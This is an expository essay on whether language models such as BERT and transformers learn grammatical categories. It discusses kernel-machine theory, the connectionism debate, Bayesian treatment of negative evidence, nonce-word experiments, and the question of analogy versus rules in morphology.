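Psychologists have a more radical example, a program that stores no summaries. Jones describes a 1968 experiment by Posner and Keele in which people learned to sort patterns of dots. Each pattern was a distorted version of its category's prototype, which people never saw during training. When tested after a delay, they did better on the prototype than on the patterns they had studied. It seemed that they must have formed a summary of each category and stored it separately.

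Hintzman's memory program MINERVA 2, from the 1980s, produced the same results without storing a prototype. It stores a separate trace of every pattern. It compares a new pattern with all the traces at once and combines their category labels, giving more weight to the most similar traces. The program classifies the prototype well because the prototype lies in the middle of the patterns that the experimenters made from it. So in this program none of the stored traces corresponds to the abstraction, which appears only when the memory is prompted.

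Argument B would be much stronger if transformers worked like MINERVA 2, which stores separate traces. Transformers have no such store, but a mathematical result suggests that this difference is smaller than one might expect.

### Is a trained network a comparison with its training examples?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considered models trained in the usual way, by many small adjustments that reduce the error. A kernel machine is an older kind of program that compares each new input with its training examples. Its output is

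y = g(Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b) (summing over every training example i)

Here x is the new input, xᵢ is a training example, and the kernel K measures how similar they are. The number aᵢ sets how much the example counts, b is a constant, and g is an optional final adjustment. *Can neural networks extrapolate? (2022)* notes that people usually choose K in advance to suit the data. With a kernel based on distance, the closest examples determine the output, much as in an exemplar model.

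The reasoning behind Domingos's result is fairly simple. Suppose the training program adjusts the weights to improve the output for one example. All inputs share the same weights, so the adjustment will usually shift the output for other inputs too, and it will shift it most for inputs that depend on the weights in a similar way. After training, the output for x is whatever it was at the start plus all the shifts that the training examples caused. Domingos therefore measures similarity as follows:

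K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

∇y(x) is a list with one number for each weight in the model, showing how much the output for x changes when that weight is raised slightly. The dot means that we compare two such lists as attention does, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The integral adds up these comparisons along the path that the weights take during training. In the formula for y, the constant b becomes the output of the untrained model, and aᵢ reflects how strongly, on average, training pushed the output for example i.

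The theorem assumes that the output and the measure of error vary smoothly with the weights and that the training steps are vanishingly small. Domingos also notes that aᵢ and b depend on the new input x, which they don't in an ordinary kernel machine. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that real training steps are large enough to introduce significant errors. But they prove an exact version for classifiers trained with steps of ordinary size, and check it on small networks. Their version requires that the untrained model give the same output for every input and that training use the standard measure of error for classifiers. A language model is a kind of classifier, since it chooses among possible next tokens, so it would be unwise to dismiss the result on technical grounds.

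Domingos concludes from it that a network's weights are in effect its training examples laid on top of one another. He also concludes that deep learning only selects from features that its designers fixed in advance, whereas most researchers believe it discovers new representations of the data. If that is right, a transformer is much closer to an exemplar model than it looks.

The trouble is that nobody fixes K in advance. It depends on the weights, and training changes the weights, so K can come to contain the very category that the comparison was supposed to replace. A tiny invented network shows how. It has to answer +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. Its input is three numbers, which record whether a word has appeared after "the", after "a" and after "to". Suppose "dog" has appeared only after "the", "idea" only after "a", and "eat" only after "to":

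- dog = (1, 0, 0)
- idea = (0, 1, 0)
- eat = (0, 0, 1)

The network multiplies these numbers by three weights and adds the results to get an internal score, h. It then multiplies h by a fourth weight, v, to get its answer. At any moment in training, the similarity that Domingos's formula adds up is

h(x) h(x′) + v² (x · x′)

where x · x′ measures how far the two words share contexts. Let the first three weights start at 0 and v at 1. "Dog" and "idea" share no contexts and every score is 0, so their similarity is 0, and so is that of "dog" and "eat". If we now train the network in very small steps, with squared error, until it gets all three words right, the first three weights end at about 0.659, 0.659 and −0.659, and v at about 1.517.

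The similarity of "dog" and "idea" has risen to about 0.43, while that of "dog" and "eat" has fallen to about −0.43. The words still share no contexts. Their similarities changed only because h is now positive for nouns and negative for verbs. We can still write the network's answers as a weighted comparison with "dog", "idea" and "eat", but the comparison depends on a distinction between nouns and verbs that the network learned.

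*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) measures this kind of change by comparing how well a network's kernel matches the task before and after training. If the match improves, the network counts as having learned useful features. The invented network's score rises from 0.58 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match.

The same thing happens in real networks. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) describes a six-layer network that learned to tell points inside a disk from points outside it. As training went on, the circular boundary between the two classes appeared in the patterns that contributed most to the kernel. This shows that a kernel can acquire a category in training. But the task was simple and the experimenters had labelled the two classes, so the result doesn't show that a transformer's kernel contains a noun category.

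Domingos could reply that the network's formula never changed, and that training only selected from what the formula already allowed. This is also true of the invented network. Even if we call this selection, it gave the network a score that separates nouns from verbs, which it did not have before.

Domingos's description fits some networks better. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that in extremely wide networks, under standard settings, the weights barely move during training, so the kernel stays the same. Researchers call this the lazy regime. A network in this regime compares examples by a measure of similarity it did not learn. But practical networks are often far from this limit, and their kernels adapt to the task. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) cites experiments in which the kernel changed rapidly early in training, after which a fixed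 kernel described the network well. A researcher who looked only at the later part of training could easily miss that such a network had learned its measure of similarity.

The theorem also seems to cover too much to settle the question. Domingos extends it to every probabilistic model trained by small adjustments, including Bayesian networks. A programmer could train a Bayesian network with a variable called "noun", and by Domingos's account it would be a kernel machine even though it had an explicit noun category.

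### Could a network contain symbols that its weights do not show?

In the 1980s, "connectionism" referred to the view that networks such as Rumelhart and McClelland's are good models of the mind. The most influential attack on it was Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which defended what they called the Classical view, that the mind works on symbols which have parts. For example, a Classical machine might write "P" whenever "P&Q" appears on its tape. It uses the fact that the symbol "A&B" contains the symbol "A", so it can handle any pair of statements in the same way. In a simple network, a unit that stands for "A&B" may activate a unit that stands for "A", but neither unit is part of the other.

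Part of their criticism applies directly to argument B. They pointed out that a network can implement a Classical system. An ordinary computer's circuits are also a network in which electrical activity spreads between simple elements, yet the computer may be running a program that sorts words into nouns and verbs. Someone who inspected only the voltages would find no nouns, and would be wrong to conclude that the program had none. Similarly, the fact that a transformer only multiplies and adds numbers does not show that it has no symbols.

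Fodor and Pylyshyn also thought that connectionists were mistaken to target explicit rules. A Classical machine needs explicit symbols for the things its rules work on, but an engineer can build the rules themselves into the wiring. For example, a program that analyses sentences has to mark "dog" as a noun somewhere, but it need not store the rule that an article can come before a noun. If this is right, Rumelhart and McClelland's network is evidence against stored rules but not against the Classical view, and anyone who uses argument B has to show that a transformer has no symbol for nouns, which is harder than showing that it has no stated rules about them.

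This shows only that a network could implement a symbolic system. The fact that a particular transformer gets its verbs right does not settle whether it implements one. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves thought that most connectionist models of their day were rivals to the Classical view, not implementations of it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already built networks with structured representations, so the dispute could not really be about whether networks have them.

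Smolensky took a position between the two. In his view, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. We can describe the network in terms of concepts and rules, but the description will be incomplete, informal or only roughly accurate. An exact account has to refer to the units. Smolensky compared this to physics, where classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics well in many situations and fails in others. He rejected the idea that networks merely implement symbolic programs, because the program would then describe the network exactly.

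Smolensky's view leads to different expectations about errors. A child who says "went" and later says "goed" seems to have lost knowledge, which is puzzling if the child had stored "the past tense of *go* is *went*" as a separate fact. On Smolensky's account, the connections that produced "went" worked well enough while the child knew only a few verbs, most of them irregular. They fail once the child learns many regular verbs, because the same connections must also produce those verbs' past tenses. Learning other words would not disrupt an exactly implemented rule in this way. So if a transformer's grasp of a category varies with a word's frequency or its resemblance to other words, that would favour Smolensky's account over an exact symbolic one, though it would not show that the transformer lacks the category.

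David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system like this: what it computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A shop's till, for example, adds up prices. It might do so using decimal or binary numbers, and with gears or chips.

Both sides in the 1980s agreed that English past tenses are mostly regular and that brains consist of neurons. They disagreed about the level between, the representations and steps. Arguments A and B are about this same level in a transformer. The same arithmetic can carry out many different procedures, depending on the weights, so the fact that a transformer has only weights and arithmetic (Argument A) doesn't settle which procedure it uses. Different procedures can also produce the same correct sentences, so what the model gets right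 (Argument B) doesn't settle it either.

Domingos's formula also belongs at the top level. It gives the same output as the trained model, at least approximately, but computes it differently. The formula requires all the training examples and a record of the weights throughout training, while a transformer in use has only its final weights. Similarly, one person may work out 12 × 9 by adding up nine twelves while another remembers the answer, and we can't tell who used which method just because both got 108.

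### When is absence evidence?

These objections do not make absence worthless as evidence. If we look for something in a place where it would probably show up and do not find it, we have some reason to think that it isn't there. Bayes' rule tells us how much:

odds of absence afterwards = odds of absence before × P(observation if absent) / P(observation if present)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the observation should not change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks a certain model is as likely to use a noun category as not, so the odds of absence start at 1 to 1. The percentages in this table are invented.

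| Observation | Probability if the category is present | Probability if it is absent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of absence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code contains no noun category | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| A sensitive test finds nothing | 10% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| An insensitive test finds nothing | 70% | 90% | about 1.3 | about 56% |

The code is the same whether or not the model has learned a noun category, so argument A leaves the chance that it has at 50%. The lack of a noun category in the code would matter only to someone who did not know whether the system was a transformer or a hand-written grammar. Domingos's theorem also has a likelihood ratio of 1, because where its conditions hold, they hold for models with and without the category.

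The sensitive test rarely misses a category that is there, so when it finds nothing, the odds that the category is absent become 4 to 1, a chance of 80%. But it also reports a category 60% of the time when there is none. A probe might do this if it picked up some other property that tends to go with being a noun. The insensitive test finds nothing 90% of the time when there is no category, but also 70% of the time when there is one. The ratio of these rates is about 1.3, so finding nothing raises the chance of absence only to about 56%. Checking BERT's 768 numbers one at a time would be a test of this sort.

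A positive result from the insensitive test is stronger evidence than one from the sensitive test. The insensitive test gives a positive result 30% of the time when there is a category and 10% of the time when there isn't. A positive result is therefore three times as likely if the category exists, and it raises the probability of the category from 50% to 75%. The sensitive test gives a positive result 90% and 60% of the time, so a positive result is only 1.5 times as likely if the category exists and raises the probability only to 60%. A researcher can therefore be right to take a positive result from a test seriously but give little weight to a negative one.

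Several weak results can add up. Five negative results from the insensitive test would raise the chance that the category is absent to about 78% if the tests were independent, but often they won't be. If all five measured only single numbers, and the model spread the category over hundreds, they would all miss it for the same reason and together provide little more evidence than one test.

Prior confidence also matters. Someone who was 90% confident that the model had the category would still be about 69% confident after a negative result from the sensitive test. Two people can therefore agree on a test's result and accuracy but disagree about how likely the model is to have the category.

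Nobody knows these percentages beforehand, whether the test is a probe or a set of grammatical puzzles. A researcher can estimate them by trying the test on models for which the answer is known, such as a network in which the researcher has planted a category and a network trained on text with the words in random order, which has little chance of learning a category. This check is imperfect because a planted category may be tidier and easier to find than one a model has learned for itself. The test would then seem more sensitive than it is, and its negative results would look like stronger evidence than they are.

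## Can success with unfamiliar words show that a model has a category?

In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a bird-like creature, told them it was a "wug", and then showed them two. Most of the children called them "wugs", a plural they could not have heard before. Linguists call such invented words nonce words. Like the children, a language model tested on nonce words cannot rely on what it has learned about a particular word.

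Success with a nonce word is good evidence for a category only if a model without the category would probably have failed. The experiments below differ considerably in how well they meet this condition.

### Teaching BERT two new words

*Testing for Grammatical Category Abstraction in Neural Language Models* (Kim and Smolensky, 2021) adapted an experiment on infants. In the original, infants heard new words in a few phrases and then listened to sentences that used those words correctly or incorrectly. The experimenters used head turns towards the sounds to infer what the infants had learned. Kim and Smolensky used BERT's probabilities instead of head turns.

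BERT's vocabulary contains about a thousand spare tokens that never occur in its training text, so their embeddings are still random numbers. Kim and Smolensky took two of these tokens and put each in a single sentence. To compare nouns with verbs, for example, they used "A blick needs two people" and "She dax at the group", where "dax" stands for a whole verb form such as "laughed". ("Blick" and "dax" are names for the reader's benefit, and BERT saw only the two unfamiliar tokens.) Both sentences had the same number of words and the new word in the same position.

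They then froze everything in the model except the two new embeddings. Training repeatedly adjusted each embedding to make the new word more probable in its own sentence. Afterwards they tested which of the two words BERT gave the higher probability in sentences it had not seen, such as "Keep everyone else company by sitting in the ___" and "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". The correct answer was "blick" in the first and "dax" in the second. Guessing would score 50%, and so would always favouring the same word.

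Kim and Smolensky did this for all six pairings of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. BERT did better than chance on every pairing, scoring from 67.3% for nouns and adverbs to 88.1% for nouns and verbs. Since the rest of the model was frozen, any information BERT had about where nouns and verbs can go must have come from its original training.

However, BERT needed an average of 51 passes through the training sentences, while an English speaker can often tell what kind of word "blick" is after hearing it once. Kim and Smolensky count this as a limitation, but the comparison is a little unfair. All 51 passes used the same sentences, so the later passes added no new evidence. The number partly reflects how much training had to change the random numbers that initially represented each new word.

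Kim and Smolensky describe success on their test as necessary for generalisation by abstraction but not sufficient, since BERT could instead succeed by analogy with a single exemplar. Suppose BERT already predicts "tent" in "A ___ needs two people". BERT uses the same embedding to read a word and to predict it, so training on "A blick needs two people" might make the embedding of "blick" almost the same as that of "tent". BERT would then accept "blick" as a noun in "sitting in the ___" only because its embedding resembles that of "tent", and people sit in tents.

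They proposed a test for this. If BERT has a noun category, embeddings throughout a whole region should work about equally well, not just a single point that happens to work.

### Does a whole region work?

Misra and Kim carried out a version of this check. They took 500 familiar, unambiguous words from each category and reduced each word's embedding to two numbers using principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. If we plot the words by these two numbers, each category has its own region.

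Misra and Kim then picked 20 random points per category from these regions and converted them back into full embeddings. They gave these to BERT as new words and reran Kim and Smolensky's test, this time without any training sentences. A word made this way has a position on the map but almost none of the detail that distinguishes "tent" from other nouns, so it is unlikely to pass the test by being a copy of one particular word.

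| Categories compared | Accuracy after training on one sentence per word | Accuracy of words sampled from the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 88.1% | 81% |
| Verb and adjective | 87.3% | 70% |
| Noun and adjective | 83.1% | 80% |
| Verb and adverb | 78.7% | 87% |
| Adjective and adverb | 71.2% | 93% |
| Noun and adverb | 67.3% | 89% |

With the sampled words, BERT scored well above chance on every pairing, which makes the single-exemplar explanation much less plausible. The three pairings with adverbs were BERT's worst after training but its best with sampled words. BERT evidently has a region that works for adverbs, but training on one sentence often failed to put the new word there.

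So a model could have a usable category and still score badly on Kim and Smolensky's test because training put the new word in the wrong place.

It is less clear whether the regions are categories or just clusters of exemplars. BERT treats words in the noun region alike in some respects, so the region counts as a category. BERT also uses the region, at least for this task, because putting a word there changes where BERT expects that word to occur. But an exemplar theorist could say the region is just the nouns in it. On this view, BERT succeeds with a new word in the middle of the region because the word resembles many nouns at once, just as Hintzman's MINERVA 2 classified a prototype it had never stored.

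Both accounts predict that BERT will succeed with words from the middle of the region, so Misra and Kim's result can't distinguish between them. Their predictions would differ for words at the region's edges. A researcher could place a new word beside an untypical noun such as "advice" and test whether BERT treats it like nouns in general or like "advice" in particular. If BERT also disfavoured plural uses of the new word, it would be relying mostly on the nearest exemplar.

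Misra and Kim think the two accounts need not conflict, which seems reasonable for BERT. The "exemplars" on their map are embeddings, which are already abstractions, rather than remembered sentences. Their experiment makes copying from one word an unlikely explanation, but analogy with many words at once remains possible.

### The same test on larger models

Researchers have since given similar tests to larger models. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used Kim and Smolensky's sentences with Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion weights. They put the example sentence in the prompt, instead of training an embedding for each new word, and measured how probable the test sentence was after it.

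Llama got only 64% right. On nouns and verbs it scored 71%, but with a strong bias towards verbs. It was right in 99% of the sentences that needed a verb and 43% of those that needed a noun. On verbs and adverbs it scored 53%, which is close to guessing.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model practice at learning words. In each exercise, it had to predict five sentences in which the same rare word had been replaced with a placeholder. After this practice, its accuracy on Kim and Smolensky's sentences rose to 83%, although none of the exercises tested grammatical categories.

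The practice changed only the embeddings of two special tokens, the placeholder and a marker between sentences. Two embeddings seem unlikely to hold the grammar of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so Llama probably already had the relevant knowledge and needed a clearer signal to treat the placeholder as a new word. If so, the original score of 64% was a poor measure of what it had learned. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the model succeeds by using abstract categories.

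They also trained small models from scratch on about 8 million words and punctuation marks, roughly as much language as a child hears in a year. These models averaged 77% on the same test. But their vocabulary was limited, so many words in the test sentences were represented only as "unknown", which may have made the task easier.

Newer chatbots do very well when explicitly asked to classify invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash each correctly classified 20 out of 20 invented verbs of transfer (like "give") and 20 out of 20 of accompanied motion (like "drag") after reading sentences that gave context. They also recognised at least 95% of invented adjectives of the "asleep" type, which cannot come before a noun. However, like the ratings that Ambridge and Blything collected, these results are answers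 to explicit questions.

### Learning a plural from pictures

Even a single sentence reveals a lot about how an unfamiliar word is used. In "A blick needs two people", "a" comes right before "blick", so the model may learn little more than that "blick" follows "a". The problem is worse for grammatical number, because words like "these" and "are" mark it directly.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided this by teaching number through pictures. They used the two-billion-weight and four-billion-weight versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text. One new word appeared in captions to pictures of a single imaginary creature, and another in captions to pictures of two. The captions were otherwise identical, for instance "Look at the [wug]" and "Look at the [wugs]". Each bracketed word was a single new token with no spelling,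 so the model could not use the final "s". As in Kim and Smolensky's experiment, training changed only the two new embeddings.

The model then had to choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The tiny [wug] jumps" and "The tiny [wug] jump". Some sentences had up to three other nouns between the subject and the verb, all of the opposite number. The smaller model averaged 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was lower than with real nouns and fell as more nouns intervened. The average was 67.4% when Studdiford and Misra used a different creature and 69.5% when they used plain pink blobs.

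In one respect, this test is more demanding than Kim and Smolensky's. Qwen had to read the new word and then choose a verb that agreed with it, without ever having seen the word with a singular or plural verb. Kim and Smolensky tested which new word BERT would put in a gap, but not whether BERT would treat "blick" as a noun when predicting the rest of a sentence containing it.

Studdiford and Misra also measured how far the embeddings moved along a line from the average plural noun to the average singular noun. The singular word moved towards the singular nouns and the plural word towards the plural ones. Both moved about twice as far after training with pictures as after training with sentences that revealed their number.

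Two features of the experiment limit what it can show. The new embeddings started near the average of 56 familiar nouns, half singular and half plural, so the model had to learn the words' number but not that they were nouns. Grammatical number in English also usually matches meaning, so the model might have connected "more than one creature" with "jump" through a category of meaning rather than grammar. A researcher could test this with a new word that behaves like "scissors", which takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair.

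### When a new verb fits no known class

A new noun usually resembles some nouns that the model already knows. Wilson, Petty and Frank (2023), in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?*, asked what happens when a new word has no such group to join. They distinguished three types of knowledge:

- **Type 0** is about one word in one context. For example, "ball" is a likely word after "the kid hit the".
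- **Type 1** connects two particular contexts for every word. Anything that can be the object of "hit" in "the kid hit the ball" can also be the subject of "was hit by the kid".
- **Type 2** connects contexts in general. Whatever the verb, the nouns that suit the object of an active sentence also suit the subject of the corresponding passive.

A model trained on enough text can appear to have Type 2 knowledge without having it. If its training text included thousands of active and passive sentences with "hit", "throw" and "eat", it could have learned the pattern for each verb separately. Wilson and colleagues therefore used new words in two experiments on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

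The first experiment tested Type 1 knowledge with new nouns. English speakers can say both "I sprayed the paint onto the door" and "I sprayed the door with the paint". The models learned one new noun, "thax", in the position of the paint and another, "gorx", in the position of the door. They saw 12 sentences, all with the same verb and pattern. The test covered eight verbs and 78 sentence patterns, including passives and questions such as "Which thax was the gorx sprayed with?". RoBERTa put the right noun in the right place 81.0% of the time, DistilBERT 82.6% and BERT 89.2%.

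In the embeddings, "thax" had moved closer to words for substances, such as "paint", and "gorx" closer to words for countable things, such as "door". This may explain the models' success, because a model could then treat "thax" as it already treated "paint" in all 78 patterns. So the result is good evidence that the models can assign a new noun to a familiar group, but it does not show that they understand how the patterns are related.

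The second experiment removed this option. Wilson and colleagues invented a verb, "blork", that took six arbitrary nouns as subjects and six others as objects. They chose nouns for which the models had no clear preference for either position, so no existing verb could serve as a guide. The models learned "blork" from 288 active sentences and then had to place the same nouns in other kinds of sentence. The test also included five MultiBERT models, versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

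In the table below, "gamer" stands for the nouns that "blork" takes as subjects, and "mushroom" stands for those it takes as objects. The percentages include only the nouns that a model had learned to place correctly in the training pattern.

| Example | BERT | Range for all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| The gamer has blorked the mushroom | 75.5% | 63.9–80.4% |
| Which mushroom has the gamer blorked? | 54.2% | 49.4–65.2% |
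| Which gamer was the mushroom blorked by? | 54.4% | 41.0–54.4% |
| The mushroom was blorked by the gamer | 55.7% | 21.4–55.7% |

The models did fairly well only when the gamer came before the verb and the mushroom after it, as in the training sentences. In simple passives, seven of the eight scored below 50%, so they tended to put the nouns the wrong way round. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a pattern based on word order, with one group of nouns before "blork" and the other after it. This pattern gives the wrong answer in "The mushroom was blorked by the gamer". It gives no answer when both nouns come before the verb, which would explain why scores on those sentences are close to chance. The MultiBERT model that did best on active sentences (80.4%) did worst on simple passives (21.4%), which supports their reading.

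The results on passives have another possible explanation. Some English verbs, such as "cost", have no passive (nobody says "five dollars are cost by the ticket"). The models had been given "blork" only in active sentences, so they might have treated it as one of these verbs. When Wilson and colleagues tested "cost", the models' predictions did follow word order in much the same way. But even "cost" can appear in active sentences where both nouns come before the verb, such as "It was five dollars that the ticket cost". The models were usually near chance with "blork" in sentences of this type too, so the objection weakens the evidence from passives but not from active sentences.

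The two experiments are also not perfectly matched. The models could not learn "blork" when only its embedding could change, so Wilson and colleagues let all the weights change and added a penalty to keep the models' other predictions roughly the same. They knew of no study showing that people can do the task, though they think a gamer who learned "I just blorked the mushroom" would have no trouble with the passive, which seems very likely.

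A model may succeed with a nonce noun because its representation space has a region for similar nouns. Such a region is a category in a useful sense, but a model can have one without any general knowledge of how active and passive sentences correspond.

Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, studied an intermediate case. They taught new verbs to small models trained on speech to children, using a single sentence such as "She pilked the ball to mommy", and then measured how readily the models accepted the other order, as in "She pilked mommy the ball". Many familiar verbs, such as "give", allow both orders, so "pilk" could join an existing class. How readily the models generalised depended on details of the first sentence, such as whether the more prominent participant came first, and Misra and Kim predict the same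 for children. A learner that only classified "pilk" as a verb that allows both orders should generalise equally readily whatever these details were.

### Removing a pattern from the training text

In all these experiments the word was new, but the model's training text contained many sentences with the same grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, instead kept the words familiar and removed a grammatical pattern from the training text.

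They chose phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their training text of 100 million words contained 2,448 such phrases. They trained some small transformers on the full text and others on a version without these phrases, with other sentences added to keep the length the same. They then tested whether the models preferred the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

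Raw probabilities would favour phrases with common words, so Misra and Mahowald used a score that corrects for this:

score(C) = (1 / |C|) × log [ p(C | preceding words) / p₀(C) ]

Here C is the phrase and |C| is its length in tokens. The top of the fraction is the probability the model gives the phrase, and p₀(C) is the probability the phrase would have if each token's probability depended only on its frequency. A high score means that the model gives this combination of words a higher probability than their frequencies alone would predict.

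Models trained on the full text gave the correct phrase the highest score in about 70% of cases. Models that had never seen the construction still did so in 47%. A model that scored the five versions at random would put the correct one first about 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same correct phrase. The 47% is well above both figures. Simple programs that used only the previous one or three words scored 0%, even after training on the full text.

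The search program may have missed a few of the phrases, so Misra and Mahowald tested how much this could matter. They put 300 of the phrases into an ungrammatical order and removed the rest. The models did not learn the ungrammatical order as they had "learned" the real one, so a few hundred missed phrases probably do not explain the 47%.

Further removals showed what the models had relied on. Removing phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", which also treat a plural quantity as a single thing, made the missing construction much less probable. Removing an equally large random set of sentences had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the missing construction. This counts against the idea that the models simply compared surface forms, but one of the largest effects came from a fairly superficial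 fact, that "a" comes before adjectives far more often than before numbers.

Misra and Mahowald also tested the effect of variety by dividing the original phrases into two halves, one with many different words in each position and one with fewer words that recurred more often. Models usually gave new examples higher scores after training on the more varied half, although varying the numbers made little difference. Type frequency therefore mattered as well as token frequency, as we would expect if the models were learning which kinds of word can fill each position.

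Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, applied the method to sentences like "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate". They removed "let alone" and three similar expressions, including "much less", from a training text of the same size. The models still scored between 92% and 98% on three tests of the grammar of "let alone", such as rejecting "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate". But when the researchers removed every sentence containing the word "let", accuracy fell to 6% or less on two of the three tests.

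They also failed to learn what it means. The sentence about the crates implies that the red one is heavier, but even models trained on the full text got only 4.9% of such items right, when guessing would have scored 25%. An item counted only if the model was right with the colours in both orders, so a model that always preferred one order would have scored zero. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the models had learned the meaning backwards. GPT-4.1, a far larger model, got 94% when asked directly. So a small model can learn where an expression belongs without learning what it means.

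The largest experiment of this kind is less encouraging. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without each of four grammatical patterns. At the two largest sizes, removing the pattern reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four. For example, the largest model preferred correct sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones such as "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the correct kind was removed from its training text.

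This conflicts with Misra and Mahowald less directly than it seems to. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns likely to depend on specific examples. Two of them involve particular words, such as "anymore" and "himself", and a model trained without these patterns loses most of its chances to learn those words. Removing them is closer to removing "let" than to removing "let alone". They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that models can reconstruct every missing piece of grammar from the rest of the language.

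In a 2024 experiment, Oba and colleagues put nonce words into models' training text. The models learned that a new word was feminine from sentences like "[wug] loves herself", but not from less direct ones like "[wug] helping the child loves herself", where another noun comes between the new word and "herself".

Researchers have begun to look for indirect evidence without guessing in advance what it will be. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), Sindlinger and colleagues estimated mathematically how much each training sentence influenced a model's judgement. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they then retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential sentences that do not contain the pattern. This lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences did.

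Most of these studies examine how a model comes to accept something new. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that few examine what stops a model from generalising too far. A test that only checks whether a model accepts new sentences can't show whether it has learned where a category ends, for instance that "laugh" does not behave like "roll".

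## Could analogy to stored examples produce the same behaviour?

Someone who knows "selfishness" can turn the invented adjective "friquish" into "friquishness" in two ways. They might apply a rule that adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness". Or they might notice that "friquish" resembles "selfish", "foolish" and "childish" and add the ending those words take, as Ambridge's exemplar theory proposes. Both methods give the same answer because all the similar words take "-ness", so the answer doesn't show which method the person used. Most tests of grammar in language models have the same problem. Plural subjects take plural verbs almost without exception, so a model that applied a rule and a model that compared new sentences with stored ones would both get the verb right.

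Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a less regular pattern in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*. English makes nouns from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" ("availability"), and those in "-ish" take "-ness". But adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary, as in "sensitivity" but "aggressiveness", and "luminosity" but "nervousness". For these words a rule and an analogy can give different answers, so researchers can check which one a language model's choices match. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that the model they tested does not use rules to form these nouns.

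### An exemplar model and a rule learner

To represent analogy, they used the Generalized Context Model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s to explain how people sort things into categories. It stores every example and compares each new item with all of them. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* treats each example as a point in a space and measures the distance between items i and j as

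dᵢⱼ = (Σ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ)^(1/r) (summing over every feature m)

Here xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m. For a word, the features describe its sounds. If r is 1, the formula adds up the differences, and if r is 2, it gives the ordinary straight-line distance. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

sᵢⱼ = e^(−c·dᵢⱼ)

The number c determines how steeply it falls. To choose an ending for a new adjective i, the model adds up its similarity to the examples that take each ending:

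P("-ity") = Σ sᵢⱼ over the "-ity" examples / Σ sᵢⱼ over all examples

If c is 1, an example at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.368 and an example at distance 3 has a similarity of 0.0498, so one close neighbour counts about as much as seven distant ones.

The rival program was the Minimal Generalization Learner, from Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*. It compares pairs of related words, notes what they share and merges its findings into broader and broader rules. From "sensitive/sensitivity" and "negative/negativity", for example, it could form the rule that "-tive" adjectives take "-ity". It scores each rule by

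reliability = cases the rule gets right / cases that fit its description

and lowers the score if there are few cases, so that a rule that has worked three times out of three can rank below one that has worked 950 times out of 1,000. For a new word, the program applies the most reliable rule that fits and ignores all the others. Because it has many rules of different strengths, it can handle a good deal of variation, which makes it a fairer opponent than a single rule for all adjectives would be.

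Either program can count types, where each different noun counts once however common it is, or tokens, where a noun that occurs a thousand times counts a thousand times.

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the difference with the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule learner had a highly reliable rule that "-tive" adjectives take "-ity", so both its versions predicted "pepulativity". Most of the similar words also take "-ity". The training text contains 88 different nouns in "-lativity" and 27 in "-lativeness". But one of the closest words is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the text, compared with only 26 for "manipulativity".

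A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose "manipulative" is at distance 1 from "pepulative" and thirteen other adjectives are at distance 3. Ten of these take "-ity" and three take "-ness", and each of their nouns occurs 100 times. These figures are invented, except for the two counts for "manipulative".

| What the model counts | Total for "-ity" | Total for "-ness" | Result |
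|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 0.87 | 0.52 | "-ity", with a probability of 63% |
| Tokens | 59 | 583 | "-ness", with a probability of 91% |

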